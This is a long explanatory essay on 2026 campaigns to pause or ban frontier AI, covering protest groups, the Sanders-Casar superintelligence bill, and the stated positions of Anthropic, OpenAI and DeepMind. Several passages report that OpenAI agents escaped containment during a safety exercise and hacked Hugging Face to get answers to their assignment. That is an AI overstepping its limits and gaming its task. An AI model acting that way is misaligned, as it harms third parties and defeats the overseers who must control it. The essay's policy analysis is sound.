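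In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, Alexander called the request reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protests would probably do more to raise awareness than to win the pledge.

By July, raising awareness had become a larger part of the plan. The demand barely changed, though it now mentioned China explicitly and insisted on a commitment instead of a statement. But Trazzi now advertised the march as "The AI Protest" and wanted speakers from across the coalition. To explain why, he pointed readers to Transformer's article on the movement's need for ordinary people and to Mehta's essay. Mehta argued that outside pressure would help people inside the companies get the resources to work out a pause. The essay also listed dangers besides extinction, including the loss of all value in human labor and the concentration of power.

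In September, Trazzi wrote that Amodei and Altman had both spent the previous week calling for government intervention in the pace of AI, and that the federal government had not responded. So the group wanted San Francisco to declare an emergency and "enforce a pause of frontier AI model development" in the city.

The request for a pause in San Francisco is hard to reconcile with the conditional pledge. It would at most stop OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google DeepMind in London and the labs in China carried on. The group had said no company could be expected to accept such a one-sided slowdown. Labs also train many of their models in data centers far from the city. The request makes more sense as a way to embarrass the federal government than as a policy, and Trazzi did call the march a "rapid-response" protest.

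The November call for a treaty between the United States and China was much closer to the original idea. Trazzi feared what companies in both countries might build. Zack M. Davis, the former software engineer at the rally, said in the AFP report that Skai.gr published that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and that the same goes for the United States and China.

A treaty would deal with several of the objections to the pledge. Governments can compel a company that refuses to sign, punish one that cheats, and apply the same rules to a lab founded next year. But the protesters also changed what they wanted to stop. The pledge covers all frontier development and would take effect as soon as the labs had joined. A ban on superintelligence would let labs keep building more powerful models up to the forbidden level. Because no one can be sure how capable a model will be before training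 it, the two governments would probably have to set the limit well below superintelligence to be safe, perhaps not far from where the pledge would have stopped the labs.

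## Groups that want more: a ban on superintelligence or a halt to AI expansion

PauseAI, Stop AI and two members of Congress think a conditional pause is not enough, and want governments to stop the labs whether or not the chief executives agree. A larger and looser alliance of unions, climate groups and student groups objects instead to what AI companies are already doing. Most of its objections would still apply if nobody built a superintelligence.

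### PauseAI's case for a treaty

A conditional pledge only works on people who want to stop, and PauseAI's leaders doubt that everyone in the race does. In a funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, divide the companies and governments involved into those that do not know about the danger, those that would stop if they saw a way to coordinate, and those willing to "gamble everyone's lives for a shot at winning the race."

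Companies that want to coordinate might join a pledge, but a single reckless company could block it. PauseAI therefore wants a binding treaty that bans training the most capable systems, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it. It does not want one country to stop alone, and da Rui and Fournes agree that a halt by one country is not a long-term solution.

PauseAI writes in its *FAQ* that almost all existing AI and most future AI would stay legal under the ban. Only the largest general-purpose systems would have to wait, until people know how to build "provably safe AI" and have it under democratic control. Because of the second condition, a lab that could prove its system safe would still have to wait if its chief executive alone decided what the system was for.

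These conditions would be hard to meet. Nobody has such a proof for today's models, and "democratic control" could mean anything from oversight by a regulator to a worldwide vote. A pause on these terms might last decades, although PauseAI describes it as temporary.

PauseAI argues that people don't need to be sure of disaster to support a pause. In its FAQ, it cites a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome at 14% on average, with a median of 5%, and asks who would board a plane if its engineers gave it those odds of crashing. The median is probably the better figure, because a few very pessimistic answers can pull up an average, but few people would board at 5% either. A pause could mean giving up more than a passenger does by skipping a flight, which weakens the comparison. The FAQ dates from the time of GPT-4, so the survey is too old to show what researchers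 think now.

### Stop AI's permanent ban, and its longer list

Stop AI does not expect anyone ever to meet PauseAI's conditions. Its case for a permanent ban is roughly that testing can show a system has behaved well so far, but not that it will keep doing so once it is more capable than the people testing it. If one failure could be final, no amount of testing is enough. A pause would also leave the labs, their chips and their investors in place, so work could resume when it ended.

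The conclusion follows if the danger is extinction and proof is impossible, but both claims are disputed. Cheaper chips would also make a permanent ban harder to enforce over time.

In November 2026, Stop AI's demands went well beyond superintelligence: no smarter AI, no new data centers, no automation of labor or schools, and no military use. The first is its old demand in plainer words. The data center demand could serve the same purpose, since labs need more computing power to train larger models. But the demands about work, schools and the military would also restrict existing models that few people expect to cause human extinction. Taken literally, "no automation of labor" would also cover much ordinary software.

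The list puts Stop AI in both camps. The group still wants to prevent extinction, but it has also taken up the complaints of people who would oppose AI in schools no matter how safe it was.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

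The ban would apply to less capable AI than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That would include AGI. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity," including by undermining the US government.

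A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which presumably means losing its right to exist. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The summary does not make the American pause conditional on a pause by China or foreign labs. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, but American companies would have to stop first. Stop the AI Race says no lab can be expected to accept this kind of one-sided slowdown. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He also dismissed voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry."

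The sponsors' best argument for a law is that labs have already made promises but, according to the sponsors, have taken no meaningful steps to back them up. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office listed three of these promises in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if they could no longer operate their systems safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The companies could answer that their systems had not yet reached that point, but each company decides for itself when they have, which is a good reason to want somebody else to decide.

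Some lab employees support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future," according to an Associated Press story by Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who also worries about superintelligence, gave the sponsors credit but wanted "a more measured approach." Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

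### Whether the bill would outlaw today's AI

The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, so that the ban applies before a superintelligence exists. These traits include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

The main objection to the bill is that these traits would ban systems that frontier labs have already built. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the traits. The first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they themselves said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI"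 and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. The article adds that people could face criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

This objection seems right about the wording. "Automate" could mean that AI does all of the research or only some of it, and AI already does some. "Possess" makes the problem worse because it could apply to a business that keeps a copy of a capable model on its own computers.

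The sponsors do not appear to have answered Reason directly. When they unveiled the bill, Casar said it would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs." His assurance covers a program that only reads X-rays, but not a general model that can also write good research code.

Their summary suggests a better reply, in which the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities." A company might then be able to keep a model after removing the forbidden ability. This could work for knowledge of how to make a virus, but it would be much harder for automated AI research, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

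A supporter could also accept the objection and say that today's most capable models *should* be illegal. Casar's reassurance would then be misleading, and the bill would be much closer to Stop AI's position than to PauseAI's.

Supporters of a ban have also debated how to draft one. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a forum post that predates the bill, argues that a law must target precursors because it has to act before the harm occurs. That supports the sponsors' general approach, but the post also argues that vague definitions will not work and that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete things. A trait that "could lead to" superintelligence is not very concrete. A compute threshold, which limits the number of calculations used to train a model, would be easier to apply, but it would miss a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

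Casar has since shown interest in a narrower law. In November he posted "Ban RSI," referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this would be a priority in the next Congress and might win some Republican votes. Such a law would address Trazzi's main fear more directly than the conditional pledge does. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which according to Reason uses the term once and never defines it.

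### The case against AI expansion

Sanders also belongs to the second camp. In March 2026 he introduced a U.S. Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). Opponents of AI expansion start with local, visible effects such as data center construction.

Their strongest argument is that people can see the harms of AI happening, or at least see them coming, without taking a view on superintelligence. A data center needs a great deal of electricity, and often water for cooling. If the local utility has to build power lines and plants to serve it, other customers may pay part of the cost through their bills. An employer can cut jobs using the models already on sale. A student who has a chatbot write every essay may never learn to write one.

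They also object to who makes the decisions. Raya Gupta, a student organizer, said in a statement quoted by Wilkins that her generation had no guarantee of jobs after college, of clean drinking water or of "any power left in politics since our elections keep getting bought by Big Tech." Unions also link concerns about jobs and democracy to corporate power. *Unions on the Frontline*, an invitation on the organizing site Action Network, blamed "billionaire-run corporations" for pushing AI and offered a discussion among four union workers about protecting jobs, the economy and democracy.

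These harms vary in size from place to place, and some could be remedied without restricting AI development. A state could make data centers pay for their own power lines, and a school could go back to handwritten exams. Gupta's last complaint is harder to fix this way, because companies that can influence elections can also influence the rules meant to restrain them. That is probably why these groups want to halt the expansion first and settle the rules afterwards.

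### Irreplaceable and the walkout of October 20

Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched in August 2026, has tried to bring these complaints together in one campaign. Its founders are climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. According to KQED, it aims to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and push for federal legislation.

Its largest action so far was a national walkout on Tuesday, October 20. KQED reported protests across 50 cities and college campuses. The protesters wanted a pause in AI development so that the public and Congress could set limits on how companies develop and use it. Before the walkout, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that students in the area were calling for a national freeze and more public oversight. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College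 Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) listed jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety as expected topics for speakers there.

The number of places is a poor measure of how many people took part. The San Francisco gathering drew about two dozen protesters, and 50 gatherings of that size would total only about 1,200 people.

Irreplaceable's sign-up page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 22 partners, including National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen, Women's March, Food & Water Watch and Sunrise Movement. Stop the AI Race and David Krueger's group Evitable are also partners. Max Blair, an organizer with Stop the AI Race, spoke at the San Francisco rally, where one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers."

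The same page shows that the two camps overlap more than their slogans suggest. It quotes seven people, five of them current or former lab staff, and none of the seven mentions water, jobs or schools. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Irreplaceable's founders come from climate, labor and civil rights work, but they evidently thought fear of extinction would persuade people to walk out.

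In *Freeze AI!*, published in *The Nation*, Lovely (2026) looked to the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s for lessons. That movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop building nuclear weapons, in a way that each could verify. Its demand was therefore closer to Stop the AI Race's conditional pause than to an unconditional American freeze.

### Three protests at OpenAI's doors

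The protests against OpenAI in August and September did not all have the same organizers, and some of the organizers are unknown, though news reports have sometimes attributed the protests to one movement.

Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT organized the occupation in Washington on August 10. More than 30 student activists entered the Gallup Building, where OpenAI has a lobbying office, and unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future." After two hours, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The organizers told Wilkins that the occupation was one of many actions in more than 20 states that month calling on politicians to "Dump Big Tech."

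Four days later, protesters in hot pink "AI agent" vests entered the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, with balloons and a chorus of "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI." Bishop (2026), in *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*, described the protest as a stop in a national campaign against AI expansion. This may have been the "Dump Big Tech" campaign, since the description and dates fit, but a link to Sunrise or QuitGPT is unconfirmed.

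The joke about rogue agents probably refers to an incident in July. More than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). So a protest against AI expansion used an example of the kind of loss of control that PauseAI and Trazzi warn about.

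It is unclear who organized the September protest at DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers. The fact that it targeted OpenAI is not enough to attribute it to Stop the AI Race or any other group.

### Where the camps agree and where they part

All of these groups want the labs to soon stop building more powerful models. They differ on what else should stop, what has to happen first, and when a stop could end.

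| | What would stop | What has to happen first | When it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race's pledge | frontier model development | every other major lab does the same | not stated |
| PauseAI | training of the most powerful general models | governments agree on a treaty | when AI is provably safe and under democratic control |
| Stop AI | AGI and superintelligence, plus new data centers and many uses of AI | a binding ban | never |
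| Sanders and Casar's bill | superintelligence, systems with a precursor trait, and other advanced development | Congress passes the bill | never for superintelligence; for other advanced development, once the new department has rules |
| Irreplaceable's walkout | AI development | Congress acts | once the public and Congress have set limits |

The camps differ most over what they would do if AI no longer threatened extinction. If a lab proved that it could build a superintelligence that would never harm anyone, PauseAI would ask who controlled it, but many of its members would be delighted. PauseAI says most people in the group consider themselves "techno-optimists." A union could be more worried than before, because a safe machine that does every job is easier to sell than a dangerous one.

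If every lab stopped training new models and instead spent the money on data centers to run and sell its existing models, Stop the AI Race would have the pause it wants. But residents near a new data center would have the same worries about water and power bills, and a nurse whose hospital was replacing staff with existing software would be no better off.

Critics of AI companies sometimes suspect that talk of extinction is a sales pitch meant to make the companies' products sound powerful. PauseAI replies that researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell were warning of this danger long before the companies did, and that businesses normally play down the risks of their products. This is a good answer to the claim that the companies invented the fear, but it doesn't rule out that they sometimes use it to their advantage.

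### Whether to broaden the message

Stop the AI Race has kept its demand narrow while inviting groups with other demands. This has helped it fill marches, since perhaps half of the July crowd came from outside AI safety circles. Unions and climate groups also have members in many more places than a San Francisco protest group.

PauseAI also needs more supporters. At its conference in Brussels in February, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Yet da Rui and Fournes say one of the strongest objections to their own work is the fear that a mass movement will "drift, polarise, or turn anti-AI". They worry that people will see them as Luddites and that newcomers could pull the movement away from its focus on catastrophic risk. They are also wary of being associated with violence.

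PauseAI's local chapters can run their own affairs but must accept a few founding documents, and the central organization can take away a chapter's right to use the name. PauseAI also avoids association with general opposition to AI, and it chooses language and partners that people across the political mainstream can accept. These rules do not bind PauseAI US.

PauseAI can control its own chapters this way, but not its partners or the press. It has not been entirely consistent itself, since it doesn't want to look anti-technology but risked doing so by calling its London protest the "March Against the Machines." Intelligibberish reported that 500 people attended that march. Da Rui and Fournes put attendance at their largest London protest, which may have been the same march, at 300.

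The worry about polarization seems justified, though partner groups may be more of a cause than the extra issues. Axios noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, have united against data centers, and both attended a conference on AI in September. Opposition to data centers can cross party lines about as easily as fear of superintelligence. But a conservative who worries about either might hesitate to join a walkout alongside Women's March and Schools Drop ICE, even if the only demand is to freeze AI.

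PauseAI's own reasoning also partly supports the other side. Da Rui and Fournes expect the movement to grow faster once people see the risk of an AI catastrophe as a threat to their own immediate interests instead of an abstract cause for future generations. But for many people the first personal reason to worry about AI will be a lost job or a higher electricity bill, and a group that avoids those subjects will have trouble reaching them.

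Drift would start to hurt the movement if politicians made concessions. A legislature could answer a broad coalition by making data centers pay more for power and limiting AI in classrooms. Many of the partners would consider that a victory and might move on to other causes. The labs could keep training more powerful models in another state, and Stop the AI Race would have lost much of its crowd without getting any closer to a pause.

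## The labs' answer: slow down together, later, once it can be checked

No major lab appears to have made the promise that Stop the AI Race wants. But in 2026 the leaders of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all said that AI development might have to slow down at some point, and their positions grew similar. They want a way for all the labs to slow down together, with governments involved and a way to check that the labs have slowed down. They have said much less about what their own companies would do.

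### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos

On a panel at Davos in January, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause if every company and country joined in. He answered "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. That answer encouraged the protesters. He also said that week that a "slightly slower pace" might be good, and Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world.

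Hassabis described what he would advocate, which is not quite the same as what DeepMind would do. His condition was also harder to meet than the protesters', because it covered every country as well as every company. He said a pause would need "international collaboration." Amodei thought "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down" would be very hard to get.

They were asking for help at a bad time. At the same meeting, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned that the institutions countries use to solve problems together were under threat.

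### What Anthropic dropped in February, and what it kept

Anthropic used to have a pause commitment that did not depend on anyone else. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This went further than the protesters' demand in one respect, since Anthropic would have had to stop even while its rivals carried on. But only a specific danger would have triggered the pause, and Anthropic could have resumed once the safeguards were ready.

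Anthropic removed the commitment when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused while the rest moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of its rivals from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the stricter ones that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Semafor reported that one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead."

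Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that one company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards. It had also found its own danger levels hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the results came in.

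A pause that depends on whether models have dangerous abilities could run into the same problem. The protesters' version avoids part of it, because it depends on whether a rival is training a new frontier model. That may be hard to find out, but it is a simpler question than whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now considered labs' safety commitments worthless. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it announced the change openly. Still, rivals have little reason to rely on a commitment that a company can withdraw before having to give anything up for it.

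Anthropic did keep two narrower promises to delay development, which appear in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version of July 8. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that can dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
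- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good.

These are probably the closest thing to a conditional pledge that any lab has published. If all of Anthropic's rivals verifiably stopped short of this level while Anthropic was about to reach it, Anthropic would have to delay too, but only until it judged its own safety argument strong enough. It would also judge whether the evidence about its rivals was clear. The board can change the policy, and Anthropic revised it four times between February and July.

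The promises have become more immediate. In November, Anthropic said in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models.

### Two papers in June

On June 4, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which many news outlets reported as a call for a pause. They argued that AI could soon be able to build its own successors, and that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They said Anthropic would help build systems to check that everyone had stopped. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause," provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

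They also listed what a credible pause would need. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to settle "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." The protesters' one-sentence demand specifies only the trigger, so Anthropic has thought this point through further than they have.

OpenAI published its own strategy paper, *Built for broad benefit*, four days later. In it, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that an international organization should eventually coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of its goals should be to let the world take joint action, "including slowing frontier development when needed." They did not say who would decide when a slowdown was needed, or whether OpenAI would slow down if others did.

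In the same paper, Altman and Pachocki named an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. They expected AI to do a significant part of the company's research by March 2028. Trazzi fears this development most, but Altman and Pachocki presented it partly as a safety measure. They argued that aligning AI is a hard research problem and that people will need AI's help to solve it in time.

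ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* corrected the headlines about both papers. ControlAI campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, so it had reason to be disappointed, but its reading of the papers is right. It also cited a CNN interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Clark whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause. Clark began by saying that the company had built powerful technology and "we're going to keep building it."

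### Watchdogs, and Altman on "pacing"

In July, Hassabis and Altman each proposed a body that could oversee the labs. Hassabis modeled his on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded organization that polices Wall Street under government supervision. Labs would at first share new models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He wanted it running within months. If it found major risks, the labs could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reported.

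This plan has a trigger, which makes it more concrete than anything OpenAI had proposed. But a check shortly before release would miss models that a lab uses only internally. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face that month was a research prototype the company never meant to release.

Altman wanted something more like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The United States would lead a forum to certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that complied would get access to frontier models and markets.

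The Hugging Face breach seems to have changed how Altman talked about speed. He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to let society prepare for new abilities, Axios reported. On July 29 he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed this need with White House officials. He also said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

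The day before Altman spoke on Capitol Hill, employees of the leading labs published the joint statement "Pacing the Frontier." Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, in thezvi, reprints the full text. The signers warned that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

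The signers wanted a pause to be possible later, but they did not ask any lab to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause."

The number of signers rose quickly. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers by August 2.

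On the first evening, the signers included 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind division, according to one count. Based on staff estimates from LinkedIn, that was nearly 10% of Anthropic, about 3% of OpenAI and about 2% of the Google group. These shares are rough, and the staff totals include people in jobs such as sales who may never have seen the statement, so support among researchers was probably higher.

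Many senior people did sign, including Amodei, Clark and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic; OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Nolan and Mowshowitz did not list Altman, Hassabis, Musk or Mark Zuckerberg among the prominent signers. Altman's absence is weak evidence of his views, because OpenAI endorsed the statement and he said the company had helped shape its language. Anthropic also endorsed it.

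The signers wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who goes by viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping." Both could sign a request for tools because it left open whether anyone would use them.

Nate Soares, who was part of the coalition behind the March protest, welcomed the statement but called it "softpedaling." He would have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research got out of control. He also objected to the opening line, which says that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed." He argued that people would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought many people would not have signed a statement that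 included the word "stop." He is probably right, because many signers were unsure that a slowdown would ever be necessary.

In September, Pachocki went further in his essay "An Alien Mind," warning that labs could not responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer." A lab could follow his advice by slowing down without stopping, and it would not have to do so immediately. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a large step toward AGI, on the Thursday before Axios reported on the essay.

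### The labs' words beside the protesters' demand

| | Who acts | On what condition | When | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race's demand | chief executives of all major labs | every other major lab credibly does the same | promise now, pause once the condition holds | public commitment |
| Hassabis at Davos | Hassabis, as an advocate | every company and country joins | not stated | spoken opinion |
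| Anthropic's policy, July version | Anthropic | it has a clear lead, or all relevant competitors can show they are safe | when a "highly capable" model is near | company policy, which the board can change |
| Anthropic's June paper | Anthropic | others near the frontier verifiably slow or pause | once systems for checking exist | expectation |
| OpenAI's June paper | the world, through a new organization | "when needed" | not stated | goal for others |
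| "Pacing the Frontier" | US government | none for building the tools | tools now, slowdown later if at all | request to somebody else |

Anthropic's June statement comes closest to the protesters' demand in who would act and on what condition. The protesters want rivals to pause "credibly" and Anthropic wants them to pause verifiably, which may mean the same thing. The main difference is that the protesters want the promise now, before anyone has built a way to check that labs have paused.

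"We expect that we would" is a forecast rather than a promise, so Anthropic would not be breaking its word if it kept going after its rivals met every condition. The wording also lets Anthropic choose between slowing down and pausing, and a lab could say it had slowed down if it started its next training run a month late.

When Anthropic withdrew a promise in February, it had to publish and defend a new policy, whereas a forecast can lapse without any announcement.

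Anthropic could get close to the pledge by changing "we expect that we would" to "we will" and leaving every condition in place. The change would not require it to stop any earlier than it already expects to. Gizmodo called the existing sentence "halfhearted" and speculated that Anthropic might have had its future shareholders in mind.

### Why the labs hold back

Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier," wrote that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues. This is a good reason to want the government involved, but a weaker reason for one chief executive to say nothing, since a lab could make its promise conditional on legal permission. "Pacing the Frontier" did not ask for an antitrust exemption.

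The labs also fear that rivals would refuse to join a slowdown, or would join and cheat. Favaro and Clark wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever kept going in secret could take the lead. They also worried that a slowdown might let the least cautious companies catch up. The pledge already allows for rivals who openly refuse, so secret cheating is a better reason for caution, and it explains why Anthropic wants a way to check compliance before it slows down.

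Anthropic adds that a lab loses influence over safety if it stops alone. Its researchers would no longer work on the most advanced models, and a less careful company would set the standard for everyone else. This is a serious argument against the commitment that Anthropic dropped, but it is much weaker against a joint pause, in which no lab would fall behind the others.

OpenAI's argument about needing AI to help with alignment applies even if everyone stops, because a pause could also delay safety researchers if they need better models to make progress. How much this matters depends on whether today's models are good enough to help. Favaro and Clark describe Claude agents that ran their own experiments on an AI safety problem and did far better than two human researchers had in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly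 to full-scale models. Still, the result suggests that researchers could do a lot during a pause with the AI they already have.

Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI signer, gave a more political reason, saying OpenAI's position was that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI progress, rather than individual labs. Most of the protesters would probably agree. But for now the labs decide the pace every time they start a training run, and a conditional promise from them would not stop a legislature from overruling them later.

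### The critics' replies

Steven Sinofsky replied to the labs that they could just stop. Anthropic argues in the June paper that one lab could pause immediately but would achieve "much less," because the pause would mainly change which company is in front. But in July, OpenAI paused at least some of its training after the Hugging Face breach without waiting for anyone else. A lab can evidently stop for a while when it is worried enough, though a pause of months or years would be a far greater sacrifice.

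Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted, suggested something in between. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research but would let everyone else use it. He thought the frontier would then "by definition" not advance. That doesn't seem to follow, because a rival could use the model to build a better one, and the plan would work only if the new leader accepted the same rule. Howard does not want AI research to slow down, but he argued that a company that says it does could start with its own research.

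Other critics suspect that the labs are asking for rules that would suit them. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) described the fear of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed to get through a complicated certification process, while a start-up or an open-source project may not.

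The charge is strongest against Altman's plan, because losing access to markets would badly hurt a small company. It is weaker against a pause, which would mainly restrict the leading companies. The labs have shown some awareness of the problem. In a footnote to its February policy, Anthropic wrote that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and OpenAI said it wanted to develop the tools for pacing alongside the open-source community. These are only intentions, and the details of any certification scheme would matter more.

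ControlAI made a broader accusation, that Anthropic and OpenAI are deliberately vague so that worried employees and politicians hear concern about safety while investors hear that the companies are going as fast as they can. The texts are vague, and Mowshowitz, who supported "Pacing the Frontier," wrote that one of its phrases was "maximally ambiguous on purpose." But people who have to agree on a joint text usually settle for vague wording, so the vagueness is weak evidence of an intention to mislead.

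The most public attack came on November 18, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The organizers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and also pointed to the commitment it dropped in February. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

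The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Their statement is better evidence that they distrust the company than that they support a pause.

In earlier writings, Anthropic said it dropped the February commitment because it thought stopping alone could make the world less safe, and that it stays in the race because it does not want less careful companies to lead. Someone who accepts both reasons can still ask why Anthropic has not made the conditional promise.

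## The case against slowing down

The labs say they might slow down together later. The Trump administration and some of the industry's biggest investors oppose any slowdown. Some of their arguments rest on money or politics, but others need an answer regardless of who makes them.

### The Trump administration's position

President Trump set out his position on AI risk in a series of social media posts in September 2026. On September 14 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that only China was happy about, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT."

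Trump was answering Amodei and Altman, who had both called for slower development that weekend. He criticized their business sense by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever wanted regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." But a warning is usually more believable when it could cost the speaker money, unless the speaker expects regulation to hurt competitors more.

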